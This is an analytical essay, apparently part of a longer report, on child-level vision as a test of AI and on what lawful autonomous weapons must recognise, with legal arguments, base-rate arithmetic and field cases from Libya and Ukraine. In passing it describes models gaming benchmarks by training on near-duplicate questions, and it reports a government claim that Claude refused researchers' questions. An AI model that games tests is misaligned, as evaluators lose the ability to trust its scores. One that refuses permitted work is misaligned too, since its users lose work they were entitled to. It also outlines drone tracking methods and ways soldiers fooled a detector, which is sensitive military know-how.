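A little probability shows why the same test can be good evidence about a child and poor evidence about a machine. The chance that someone who passes has the general ability is

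P(ability | pass) = P(pass | ability) × P(ability) / P(pass)

Suppose half of a group of children have the ability, and 95% of those who have it pass a test for it, but only 5% of the others do. A child who passes then has a 95% chance of having the ability. Now suppose 95% of machines with the ability also pass, but so do 60% of those without it, because they have trained on similar questions or found a shortcut. If half the machines have the ability, a pass raises the probability only from 50% to about 61% (0.475 / 0.775). The same test is weaker evidence of the ability in machines because its designers relied on facts about people that don't hold for machines.

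A score can therefore rise without the ability improving. Hendrycks and colleagues write that some companies train models on questions very similar to those in the test. A network may also learn to rely on fur in a test meant to measure whether it recognizes animals. Or a model may use a strength to compensate for a weakness, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a capability contortion. Their main example is a model with no lasting memory that rereads an enormous transcript every time it answers. Writing a program to trace a line in a picture is a similar workaround, and models were able to do this when their BabyVision scores rose sharply in 2026.

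Brooks also worried about setting goals for researchers, because he thought competitions encourage groupthink and attempts to game the rules. His example was the Turing test. Turing had used a conversation game to discuss whether machines could think, but other people turned it into a contest, which rather stupid chatbots eventually won. Brooks expected any precise test of child-like vision to go the same way.

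But his own evidence shows how hard it is to do without tests. He treated one performance, a two-year-old on stage naming his key, as proof of competence. By his own reasoning that was fair for a child, but it leaves open what would be enough for a machine. Any judgement formed after long acquaintance with a machine is also based on its performances. It differs from a test mainly in that there are more of them and nobody chose them in advance.

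Testers can copy both features. Hendrycks and colleagues define each ability by describing the task, and let evaluators use the best questions available at the time. They treat passing any one set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. They also recommend rewording questions or substituting similar ones, to catch models that have memorised the answers. A test of child-level recognition would then use new photographs and drawings each time, showing objects that the machine's makers could not have predicted. A machine that kept passing would have something very close to what Brooks means by competence.

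### What a pass or a failure tells us

A three-year-old's vision isn't sufficient for general intelligence. A typical three-year-old has it by definition, but she can't do most of the intellectual work that adults do. Some of the networks in Bern matched people on distorted photographs, but they could only choose a label.

Child-level vision is a prerequisite for AGI only if the definition of AGI includes it, as Hendrycks and colleagues' definition does. If AGI means doing most intellectual work, sight is not strictly necessary, since blind people can do such work. It is more plausible that a generally intelligent machine needs reliable knowledge of objects and space from some source. GPT-4's full marks for common sense suggest that text can supply some of this knowledge, but nobody has yet built a generally intelligent machine that learned from text alone.

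The standard was more useful as an indicator, at least in 2015. Machines then lacked so many human abilities that poor vision was a fair sign that others were missing too, and vision, unlike common sense, was easy to observe. But vision could improve without the other abilities. Object recognition improved enormously after 2012, while programs that could label a photograph still couldn't describe anything else about it. Narayanan points out that people used to cite vision as an example of Moravec's paradox and stopped once machines became good at it. He thinks those who now expect robotics to stay hard for the same reason are taking false comfort.

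Passing a test of child-level vision is now weak evidence of general intelligence, because several of the best machines can probably recognise clear photographs of everyday things as well as a three-year-old, yet they lack other abilities that people have. Failing would be more informative. Designers have cameras, photographs and good training methods, so a machine that still couldn't recognise a chair would probably have other serious gaps. Long-term memory looks like a better single sign than vision of how far machines are from general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call it perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and GPT-5 scored no better on it than GPT-4.

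## Whether a lawful autonomous weapon requires child-level vision

Premise 4 holds that a reliable autonomous weapon must recognise everyday objects as well as a three-year-old does. The reasoning is that a weapon must be able to tell ordinary things apart to tell whom it may lawfully kill, even if naming objects has no military use in itself.

### What the law requires

The central rule is the principle of distinction. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct their operations only against military objectives. The rule is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the Protocol, such as the United States.

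Other articles prohibit attacks on soldiers who clearly surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves. Attackers may target a civilian only while he is taking a direct part in the fighting. If they doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must treat him as one, and they must do everything feasible to check a target before attacking.

The law permits some attacks that will kill civilians. An attacker may bomb an ammunition depot knowing that a nightwatchman will die, provided that the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive compared with the military advantage (the rule of proportionality) and that he can't get the same result with less harm.

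### Sharkey's case against the machines

Noel Sharkey, then a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, argued that robots could not meet these requirements. In a newsletter article from the winter of 2008, he imagined a robot in a city at war killing a child who had pointed her ice cream at it because she wanted to share. He wrote that robots could not even tell weapons from other things. According to Hartley's news item *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots*, from about 2009, Sharkey told a meeting in London that a robot able to tell friend from foe was at least 50 years away.

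A weapon that shoots people for pointing guns must be able to recognise a gun. The ice cream is the best example given for premise 4, because a three-year-old would not mistake an ice cream for a gun. Two-year-olds in Smith's experiment recognised things like ice creams even when they were shown as a few plain blocks.

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, lists three things that robots lack, and adequate sensing is only the first. Cameras, lasers and heat sensors might show that something is a human being but not much more, and British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. Robots also lack a usable definition of a civilian, because a program needs exact instructions and the Protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Finally, they lack the battlefield awareness and common sense that soldiers use to understand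 what is happening around them.

The lack of an exact definition of a civilian in computer code is a weaker objection than it was, because neural networks learned to recognise chairs from labelled examples without an exact definition of a chair. Examples help less with civilians because civilian status doesn't depend on appearance. A farmer who fires at a patrol is a lawful target while he is firing and may be a protected civilian again the next morning, in the same clothes, so a photograph of his face can't show which he is.

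By 2012 Sharkey had also changed his forecast. He thought machines might manage some limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but he suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, meaning no practical amount of computing would achieve it. He gave no calculation for either judgement. If he was right about common sense, a weapon with a three-year-old's eyesight would still be unlawful in most places where civilians live, so his argument implies a far stricter requirement than premise 4 does.

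### Tanks in an empty desert

The legal scholars Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) reply in *Out of the Loop* that critics confuse whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, as biological weapons are, with whether someone has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, Iraq fired Scud missiles at cities, which was unlawful because the missiles couldn't reliably hit any military target there. Firing the same missiles at troops in open desert would have been lawful.

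Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a military may lawfully use an autonomous weapon that can't tell a civilian from a soldier if no civilians are present. It could use one against a tank formation in a remote desert, or from warships on the high seas far from any shipping route, because the person who chose the place has already made that distinction. Schmitt and Thurnher add that the weapon must be unable to leave the area, and that its operating time should arguably be limited too, since few places stay empty of civilians forever. They accept that a weapon designed to attack people in cities would be unlawful in itself unless it could distinguish civilians from combatants.

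Many weapons don't need pictures to find a target, so they don't need a child's ability to recognise things like keys and giraffes. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons, points out that a weapon aimed at equipment needs only to recognise the signature of a particular type of equipment. Some missiles home in on a radar's radio signal, some anti-tank weapons find armour with high-frequency radar, and missile defences identify targets by speed and heading.

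Such a signature can still mislead. Sharkey's example is the Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects a radar, checks the signal against a database, and dives on the radar if it isn't friendly. It can't tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. An anti-tank weapon might attack a large construction vehicle. In each case the weapon has recognised the signature it was built to find, and better recognition of everyday objects would help only if it also looked at the surroundings. Schmitt and Thurnher would say that the risk limits where a commander may use the weapon.

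Even in an empty desert, the crew of a tank may try to surrender, and a missile guided by radar will not detect their white flag. Defenders answer that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. A pilot who strafes a trench at high speed can't see who is already wounded, and the law does not require him to. That is a fair account of how the law treats existing weapons, but to some extent it rewards the use of weapons that can't see. The duty to take precautions limits this. Schmitt and Thurnher say that an army must use another weapon if it has one that would cause less harm to civilians without sacrificing success or safety. The duty they describe protects civilians, but it does less for a crew trying to surrender.

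### Uniforms, raised hands and toy guns

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller thinks machines could lawfully target people as well. He argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics exaggerate how often an attacker has to judge what someone is thinking. A soldier in enemy uniform is normally a lawful target whatever he is thinking, so the task is to recognise the uniform. A soldier who wants to surrender has to show it, for example by laying down his weapon and raising his hands. Otherwise, his enemies may still shoot him.

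This makes much of distinction a matter of recognising objects and gestures, which is closer to premise 4 but still falls short of it, because a program can learn one army's uniforms without learning what a spoon is. If soldiers knew that weapons identified them by their uniforms, some would take the uniforms off, although the law requires them to distinguish themselves from civilians. The weapons would then have to identify soldiers in some other way, and civilians would be in more danger than before.

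In civil wars, fighters often wear no uniform, and civilians may carry guns for protection. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* recommends that a weapon treat people as civilians until they do something openly hostile, such as aiming a rifle at friendly troops. A machine can wait for this, because nobody dies if the enemy shoots it first. But the same rule would make it fail to recognize a lookout, a man who directs mortar fire by mobile phone, or a woman who carries supplies to a fighting unit. All three can count as taking a direct part in the fighting, even though what they do may look like ordinary life.

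Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against these weapons, gave a harder case in 2012. Two children play with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. The organisation thought a person would understand the scene, but a machine might see two armed people and a third charging. Heller answers that the main question is whether the guns are real, which is again object recognition. As evidence that machines do this well, he cites a commercial security product that identifies some types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. If the toys look exactly like real guns, he says, the best clue is what the mother is shouting, and a machine could recognise her words as well as a soldier could.

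His answer is more than enough for the legal point, but it doesn't settle the practical one. Someone would have to build a weapon that can pick up the shout, process the local language, connect the shout with the children, and give it more weight than two apparent rifles. A language model could probably do each of these things with a clear recording, but an accuracy figure for a security camera isn't evidence of whether a small drone could do them all in a noisy street.

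### The comparison with soldiers

Schmitt and Thurnher use two cases to show that human control does not rule out mistakes either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew believed was descending to attack, although the ship's own computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew past two American helicopters over northern Iraq, looked at them closely, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

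Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who did research for the US Army, argued that a machine only has to do better than soldiers and doesn't have to be perfect. He was convinced that robots could behave "more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". Robots feel neither fear nor anger, and to confirm a target they can take risks that no one should ask a person to take.

Sharkey objects that Arkin had designed only the last stage of such a machine. Arkin's software would check a proposed attack against the rules, but it relied on other systems, which nobody had yet developed, to identify what was there. By itself it could not distinguish a baby from a wounded soldier, or a grandmother in a wheelchair from a tank. Even flawless rules don't help if those systems misidentify the target, so Arkin's argument depends on good machine vision as much as premise 4 does. But his argument requires the machine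 to be better than a frightened adult at picking out lawful targets, regardless of how it compares with a calm three-year-old.

Heller takes Arkin's side. He says critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks clearly and keeps his temper, when decades of psychological research show how badly people judge under stress. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that soldiers are reliable, but it can't show that machines are better, because that requires error rates for both on the same task. Heller admits that there is no obvious way to compare soldiers and machines in the case of fighters who pretend to surrender.

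The philosopher Robert Sparrow rejects judging autonomous weapons by whether they kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. He argues that an officer whose unit deliberately or carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse this by pointing out that other units kill three. People are able to refrain from such killing, so Sparrow thinks we may demand perfection of them even though we seldom get it. In his view, sending in a machine that will predictably hit civilians is defensible only if the number of deaths is all that matters.

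Sparrow is right about deliberate and careless killing, which the law forbids however few the victims. His argument is harder to apply to honest mistakes, because no one can promise never to misjudge a shape in bad light, and Schmitt and Thurnher say the legal standard for both people and machines is reasonableness. Using a machine with a known error rate falls somewhere between these cases, because the commander who releases it doesn't misjudge any particular person but knows roughly how many mistakes it will make.

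*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* considers a hypothetical attack on an enemy command centre in a city. The building usually has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. The attacker could use a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or an armed drone. The drone recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so it would probably kill three to five of the civilians. The article argues that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be too, and that choosing the bomb would then be illegal because it would do more harm.

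According to the article, only people attack in the legal sense, and the attacker has aimed both the bomb and the drone at the command centre. This is a reply to the objection that the drone picks out the cleaner, whereas the bomb kills her because she happens to be there. In practice, the reply works because the attacker has a building to aim at.

If the same drone were released in a market street where the only military targets were a few fighters in the crowd, there would be no lawful bombing to compare it with. The argument therefore applies only where a less selective weapon would already have been lawful. Within those limits it counts against premise 4, because the drone could be lawful without being able to distinguish a mop from a rifle, which a three-year-old could probably do.

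### The open letter of July 2015

Four months after Li's TED talk, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". Its example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain pre-defined criteria. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The letter was announced on July 28 at an artificial intelligence conference in Buenos Aires. By the next day, more than 1,700 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics and more than 11,000 other people had signed it, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015).

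The signatories did not think that machines were about to match people in general. *Five things to know about artificial intelligence and its use*, an Associated Press report (Lardner, 2015), says experts put a robot like the cunning android in the film *Ex Machina* at least 25 years away. One signatory, Oren Etzioni, said robots couldn't even grip things. A program can recognise faces without recognising anything else, and another signatory, Bart Selman of Cornell University, said that face recognition already worked better than people did and that someone could combine it with surveillance cameras to hunt individuals down.

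Sharkey's fifty years was an estimate of when a robot could tell friend from foe well enough to obey the law, whereas the letter's "within years" refers to deployment that is feasible "practically if not legally". The letter's signatories feared buyers such as terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. Someone who wants to kill every man of a certain age in a district doesn't need a machine that spares the girl with the ice cream. Premise 4 is therefore false if it covers any weapon that works, lawful or not, and believing it could make people think such weapons are further off than they are.

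### Too much and too little

As a claim about lawful weapons, premise 4 asks for too much in some cases and too little in others.

| Target | Must the weapon have child-level recognition? | Would child-level recognition be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Radar transmitter | No, its radio signal identifies it | No, a child can't detect the signal |
| Tank in an empty desert | No, its shape or radar signature will do | Perhaps, unless the crew surrenders |
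| Soldier in uniform | No, the weapon needs to know the uniform | No, it must also recognise surrender and incapacity |
| Fighter in ordinary clothes | In part, since it must not take harmless things for weapons | No, his status depends on what he is doing |

The premise comes closest to the truth in the last row. A weapon used in a city street will encounter umbrellas, crutches, cameras and ice creams. It doesn't have to identify them, but it must not mistake them for guns. Because nobody can list in advance everything that might resemble a gun, avoiding that mistake takes broad experience of ordinary objects, which is much of what a three-year-old has.

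A three-year-old couldn't judge targets. She may think a man surrendering with his hands up is playing or wants to be picked up. She doesn't know that a medic in uniform is protected or that a wounded man may still be reaching for a grenade. She also couldn't decide whether destroying a tank is worth killing a passer-by. Schmitt and Thurnher doubt that machines will soon be able to judge military advantage either, and expect commanders to set the limits before launch.

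### What "reliable" has to mean

Suppose a drone watches a district of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are combatants. It detects 95% of the combatants and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians as combatants. It flags 19 combatants (0.95 × 20) and about 20 civilians (0.02 × 980). Although the drone classifies about 98% of the people correctly, about half of the people it would attack are civilians.

The reason is that civilians outnumber combatants by 49 to one, so a small error rate among them produces as many flags as a high success rate among the combatants. In general, the chance that a flagged person is a combatant is

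P(combatant | flagged) = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of combatants in the population (the base rate), *d* is the share of combatants the drone detects, and *f* is the share of civilians it wrongly flags. The table shows the same drone in different places.

| Combatants per 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged |
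|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 8% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |

No single accuracy figure can show that a weapon is reliable. The 95% that Heller quotes for the security product is little help to a commander who doesn't also know how often the product reports a weapon where there is none, and how many armed people to expect.

To bring civilians down to one in 20 of the people flagged in the district with 20 combatants, the drone could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 1,000. By the rule of thumb for rare errors, testers would have to show it about 3,000 civilians without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that its error rate was that low, and those civilians would have to resemble the ones in the district. Looking twice helps less than it would if the two looks were independent, because a mop that resembles a rifle in one frame will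 probably resemble it in the next. Two independent looks would reduce the 20 wrongly flagged civilians to fewer than one.

The legal rule on doubt fits this arithmetic fairly well. Schmitt and Thurnher say the law allows some doubt, up to the point at which a reasonable attacker with the same information would hesitate. They suggest that designers could give the machine a threshold of doubt above which it would not fire, and commanders could adjust it before launch. They think more doubt is tolerable on an active battlefield than somewhere quieter. The base rate is another reason to adjust the threshold, because the same flag is much stronger evidence where half the people are combatants than where one in 50 is. A stricter threshold spares more civilians but also lets more combatants go.

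An autonomous weapon is reliable only for a particular kind of target, in a particular place and for a limited time. Within those limits, nearly everything it attacks must be a lawful target, and the civilian deaths caused by its remaining errors must be neither excessive nor avoidable by other means. The commander must know its error rates from tests in similar conditions, including tests against an enemy who disguises his equipment or alters objects to fool the network. The same standard applies to soldiers, and an army that claims its machines make fewer errors than soldiers would have to measure the error rates of both.

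## What weapons have recognised in tests and in war

Armed forces began using weapons that find their own targets long before neural networks could label photographs well. Some of those older weapons recognise only one kind of signal. Newer ones often carry cameras, but public evidence suggests that they also need much less recognition ability than a three-year-old has, usually because a person still picks the target.

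### Homing on a radar

The Harpy was on sale in the 1990s. Sharkey uses it as an example of a weapon that can't tell an anti-aircraft station from a school. It fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because nobody approves the particular radar it attacks. People decide beforehand which signals to load into its database, and where and when to send it.

It recognises a pattern of radio pulses. A radar sends out short pulses and times their echoes, and types of radar differ in the frequency, length and spacing of their pulses. If an air-defence radar sends 500 pulses a second and a ship's navigation radar sends 2,000, a receiver can tell them apart in a small fraction of a second without any information about what either radar looks like.

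An enemy might build a cheap transmitter that copies a real radar's pulses, so that the weapon destroys a decoy. The enemy might also switch off the real radar, leaving the weapon with nothing to detect. A camera might help the weapon recognise the decoy, but armies bought the weapon without one.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries explosives, circles over an area and dives on its target. People often cite it as the first autonomous weapon to have hunted human beings. The evidence comes from a March 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts on Libya.

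The panel was describing fighting in 2020, when forces allied with the UN-recognised government drove Khalifa Haftar's forces back from Tripoli. The key passage appears in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study by the International Committee of the Red Cross. According to the panel, unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops, and the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

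This passage establishes less than people usually claim. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary remotely piloted aircraft carried out any given attack. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute for the law of war at the West Point military academy, calls this a possible use and notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. The remark about connectivity describes what the weapons could do, not what they did in a particular attack. A drone that can attack without a radio link might still be flying at a truck that a person chose a minute earlier.

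Statements from the manufacturer, STM, don't resolve this. The Independent reported that STM said the drone used machine learning to classify objects and to select and engage targets. After the UN report came out, Shephard Media published an article titled *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Both statements could be true if the software proposes a target and an operator approves it. But they may also differ because a company has reason to emphasise a drone's abilities to buyers and play down its dangers to others.

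So the case doesn't show how well the Kargu-2 recognises anything, but it does show that armed forces fielded a weapon that the panel judged able to attack without a person watching. If the panel was right, they fielded it without waiting for proof that it saw as well as a child.

### Project Maven

More figures are available for Project Maven, an American military programme that looks for objects in drone and satellite pictures. Google built the first version around 2017 and gave up the contract after employees protested. The data company Palantir then took it over.

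The first product to reach the field, in December 2017, searched video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One, says that a week into combat trials the product identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. It saved analysts some of the tedious work of labelling footage, and they could ignore any labels they saw were wrong.

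By 2020 the programme was closer to firing weapons. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise that summer at an army base in North Carolina. The software scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers, who had access to the same images, to confirm the choice. Once they agreed, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

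That check matters because Maven has done clearly worse than people. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers can correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives the same two overall figures but applies them to objects in general, so they may not refer only to tanks.

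The 80% figure is for video from a reconnaissance drone, while the later ones cover various kinds of imagery, including satellite pictures in which a tank may be only a few pixels long, so the drop to 60% doesn't mean that Maven got worse. None of these figures shows how often Maven reports a tank where there is none. The earlier arithmetic about civilians and combatants depends heavily on that rate.

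### Snow and somersaults

Maven's trouble with snow looks like distribution shift, the same kind of problem that ObjectNet showed with chairs on their sides. Snow covers a tank's paint and tracks, softens its outline and changes its contrast with the ground. If most of the training pictures came from places without snow, a network would have had little chance to learn which features stay visible in it. Soldiers probably find snow-covered tanks harder to spot too, so a fair comparison would test both on the same snowy pictures.

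Shifts like this also make any single accuracy figure hard to interpret. If *s* is the share of snowy pictures in a test, the overall accuracy is

accuracy = *s* × (accuracy in snow) + (1 − *s*) × (accuracy without snow)

Suppose Maven scores 30% on snowy pictures and 60% on others. It would score 57% on a test in which 10% of the pictures are snowy, but 36% in a winter campaign in which 80% are. A commander who had seen only the test score would expect the program to perform much better in the campaign than it would.

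Human opponents can deliberately produce a much larger shift. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the American military, built a system to detect approaching people as part of the Squad X programme. Hauptman's *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* recounts a trial from a book by Paul Scharre, a former soldier who studies military technology. A squad of marines found ways past the detector within a day.

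According to Scharre's account in Business Insider, two marines hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way. Another held fir branches and pretended to be a tree, and others somersaulted. The system detected none of the eight. Scharre explains that it had been trained on people walking, so it could not recognise people somersaulting.

Eight marines are a small sample. A detector that caught disguised marines 30% of the time would still miss all eight about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058), so the true detection rate may have been above zero. The date of the trial is also unclear, and later detectors may do better. But the marines were not experts on neural networks, and they needed only a box, some branches and a day to experiment, while an enemy would have far longer.

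Scharre writes that a person would easily have seen through the tricks, and a three-year-old probably would have too. But only some of the tricks test child-level recognition as defined here. A somersaulting marine is a familiar thing in an odd position, which the definition covers. The marines under the box are hidden, so the child would have to infer from the box's movement and the giggling that someone is inside. A weapon that named objects as well as a child could correctly label the box and still let the marines past.

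### The last stretch in Ukraine

In Ukraine, image recognition has made small drones much more effective by performing a very limited task. The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Electronic jamming can break the radio link, and a drone that loses contact just before it reaches its target usually misses.

Terminal guidance, also called last-mile targeting, takes over at that point. The Kyiv Independent explains that the pilot clicks on a target, such as an air-defence launcher, while the video link still works. The drone keeps the target in view and flies towards it even if the link fails. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* says the drone can cover 100 to 1,000 metres by itself. At 25 metres per second, that takes four to 40 seconds.

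The drone doesn't have to know what the target is. A simple tracker saves the small patch of the picture that the pilot selected, then searches each new video frame for the place that matches it best. If *T* is the saved patch and *I* is the new frame, the software tries different shifts (*u*, *v*) and picks the one with the smallest total difference in brightness:

*D*(*u*, *v*) = sum over the pixels of (*T*(*x*, *y*) − *I*(*x* + *u*, *y* + *v*))²

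The drone steers to keep the best match in the middle of the picture. As the drone gets closer, the target looks bigger, so the software has to keep updating the patch. If the target drives under trees, the best match may be a patch of leaves, and the tracker can lose the target. Better software reduces such failures, but it still follows a patch. The Kyiv Independent compares the technique to the focus tracking in a good digital camera.

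Two sets of figures suggest that autonomous guidance greatly increases the share of drones that hit their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, found that autonomous navigation raised this share from 10–20% to about 70–80%, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary data from one brigade, where the rate rose from 20% to 80% with a vision module that costs about $70, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. That increase would reduce the average number of drones needed per hit from five to 1.25.

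The figures are rough. Bondar also describes the improvement as "three- or four-fold", but the midpoints of her two ranges give a fivefold increase. Conditions may also have differed between the flights with and without guidance, though easier targets or better weather are unlikely to explain all of an improvement this large.

A high hit rate doesn't show that the drones recognise things well. If jamming cuts the link on three flights out of four, and a pilot with a working link hits the target 80% of the time, the overall hit rate is 0.25 × 80%, or 20%. If the drone can finish every flight as well as the pilot would have, the rate rises to 80%. This example is invented, but it reproduces the brigade's figures without any improvement in telling a tank from a tractor. A strike also counts as a hit if the pilot mistakes a tractor for a tank and the drone destroys it.

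Some drones use a form of recognition. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a speaker distinguishes last-mile navigation from automatic target recognition, which helps the operator notice objects and lock on to one. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies sell both functions as software that works on many kinds of drone. Ukraine has also retrained publicly available models on footage from the front. This is a sensible way to address distribution shift, because the training images show the same vehicles, mud and camouflage that the drone will encounter.

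Russia has taken a similar approach. The developers of its Tyuvik attack drone announced serial production in May 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports their claim that the drone strikes autonomously after operators have determined the target. Here too, a person makes the judgement that premise 4 is about.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, still hopes that full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's drone forces by a hundred. Bondar expects battlefield AI to support people in the near future, not replace them. If she is right, better recognition will mostly change how quickly a pilot finds a target. Azhnyuk's plan would require much better recognition, because one person can't check the targets of a hundred drones at once.

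### What American policy asks for

American policy on autonomous weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09, is mainly about human control. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, says the policy requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, meant to ensure that the design lets commanders and operators exercise judgement over the use of force. A weapon with quite poor recognition could meet this requirement if its users knew how poor it was and chose their targets accordingly.

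A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and says that the speed of war may require fully autonomous ones. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

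In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Many of these may be remotely piloted, so the word "Autonomous" in the command's name doesn't show that the Pentagon considers machine recognition good enough to work without people.

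### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over reliability between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, reached the courts. Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or use in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use".

In February, the company's chief executive set out its position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to defending democracy and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be needed too. He wrote that he had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that it had not accepted.

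Amodei gave no error rates and didn't say which failures worried him most. He also doubted that such weapons could match the critical judgement of trained troops, so his objection covers more than vision. His argument concerns general-purpose models like Claude. A Harpy or a drone with a $70 tracker doesn't use one, so the argument doesn't show that every autonomous weapon is unreliable.

In March, Hegseth shut Anthropic out of military contracts by designating it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California called one designation "illegal and baseless" (The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*, 2026). A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

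*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains the difference. Lin read the first law as requiring a bad motive, and she found none. The appeals court held that the second law has no such requirement, so the Pentagon needed only a reasonable concern about risk. The government had offered evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. It also said that Anthropic had told the Pentagon a possible operation would break the company's terms of use.

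The two sides meant different things by an unreliable system. Anthropic feared that a weapon running on its model would attack the wrong people, while the Pentagon feared that the model would refuse to work in the middle of an operation. A model could fail in both ways, and making it more cautious would tend to reduce the first risk but increase the second. The appeals court considered only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, so its ruling is not evidence that such a model could tell a soldier from a civilian.

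Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18.

### The talks in Geneva

International rules might one day set a standard of reliability, but no treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

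UN talks on regulating autonomous weapons made some progress in 2026. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that a group of government experts agreed on its final report on September 4. The report lists possible elements of an agreement but leaves open whether the agreement should be binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked states to turn these elements into a treaty within a year.

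The member states argued in Geneva from November 16 until after 4 a.m. on November 21. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The compromise gives the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

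The Red Cross was disappointed. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under such a rule, states could probably keep the Harpy, with limits on where they used it, because it targets equipment. A drone that chose individual fighters would be illegal however well it recognised them. States would therefore not have to decide how accurate a machine must be before it may select a person to kill.

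### Missing error rates

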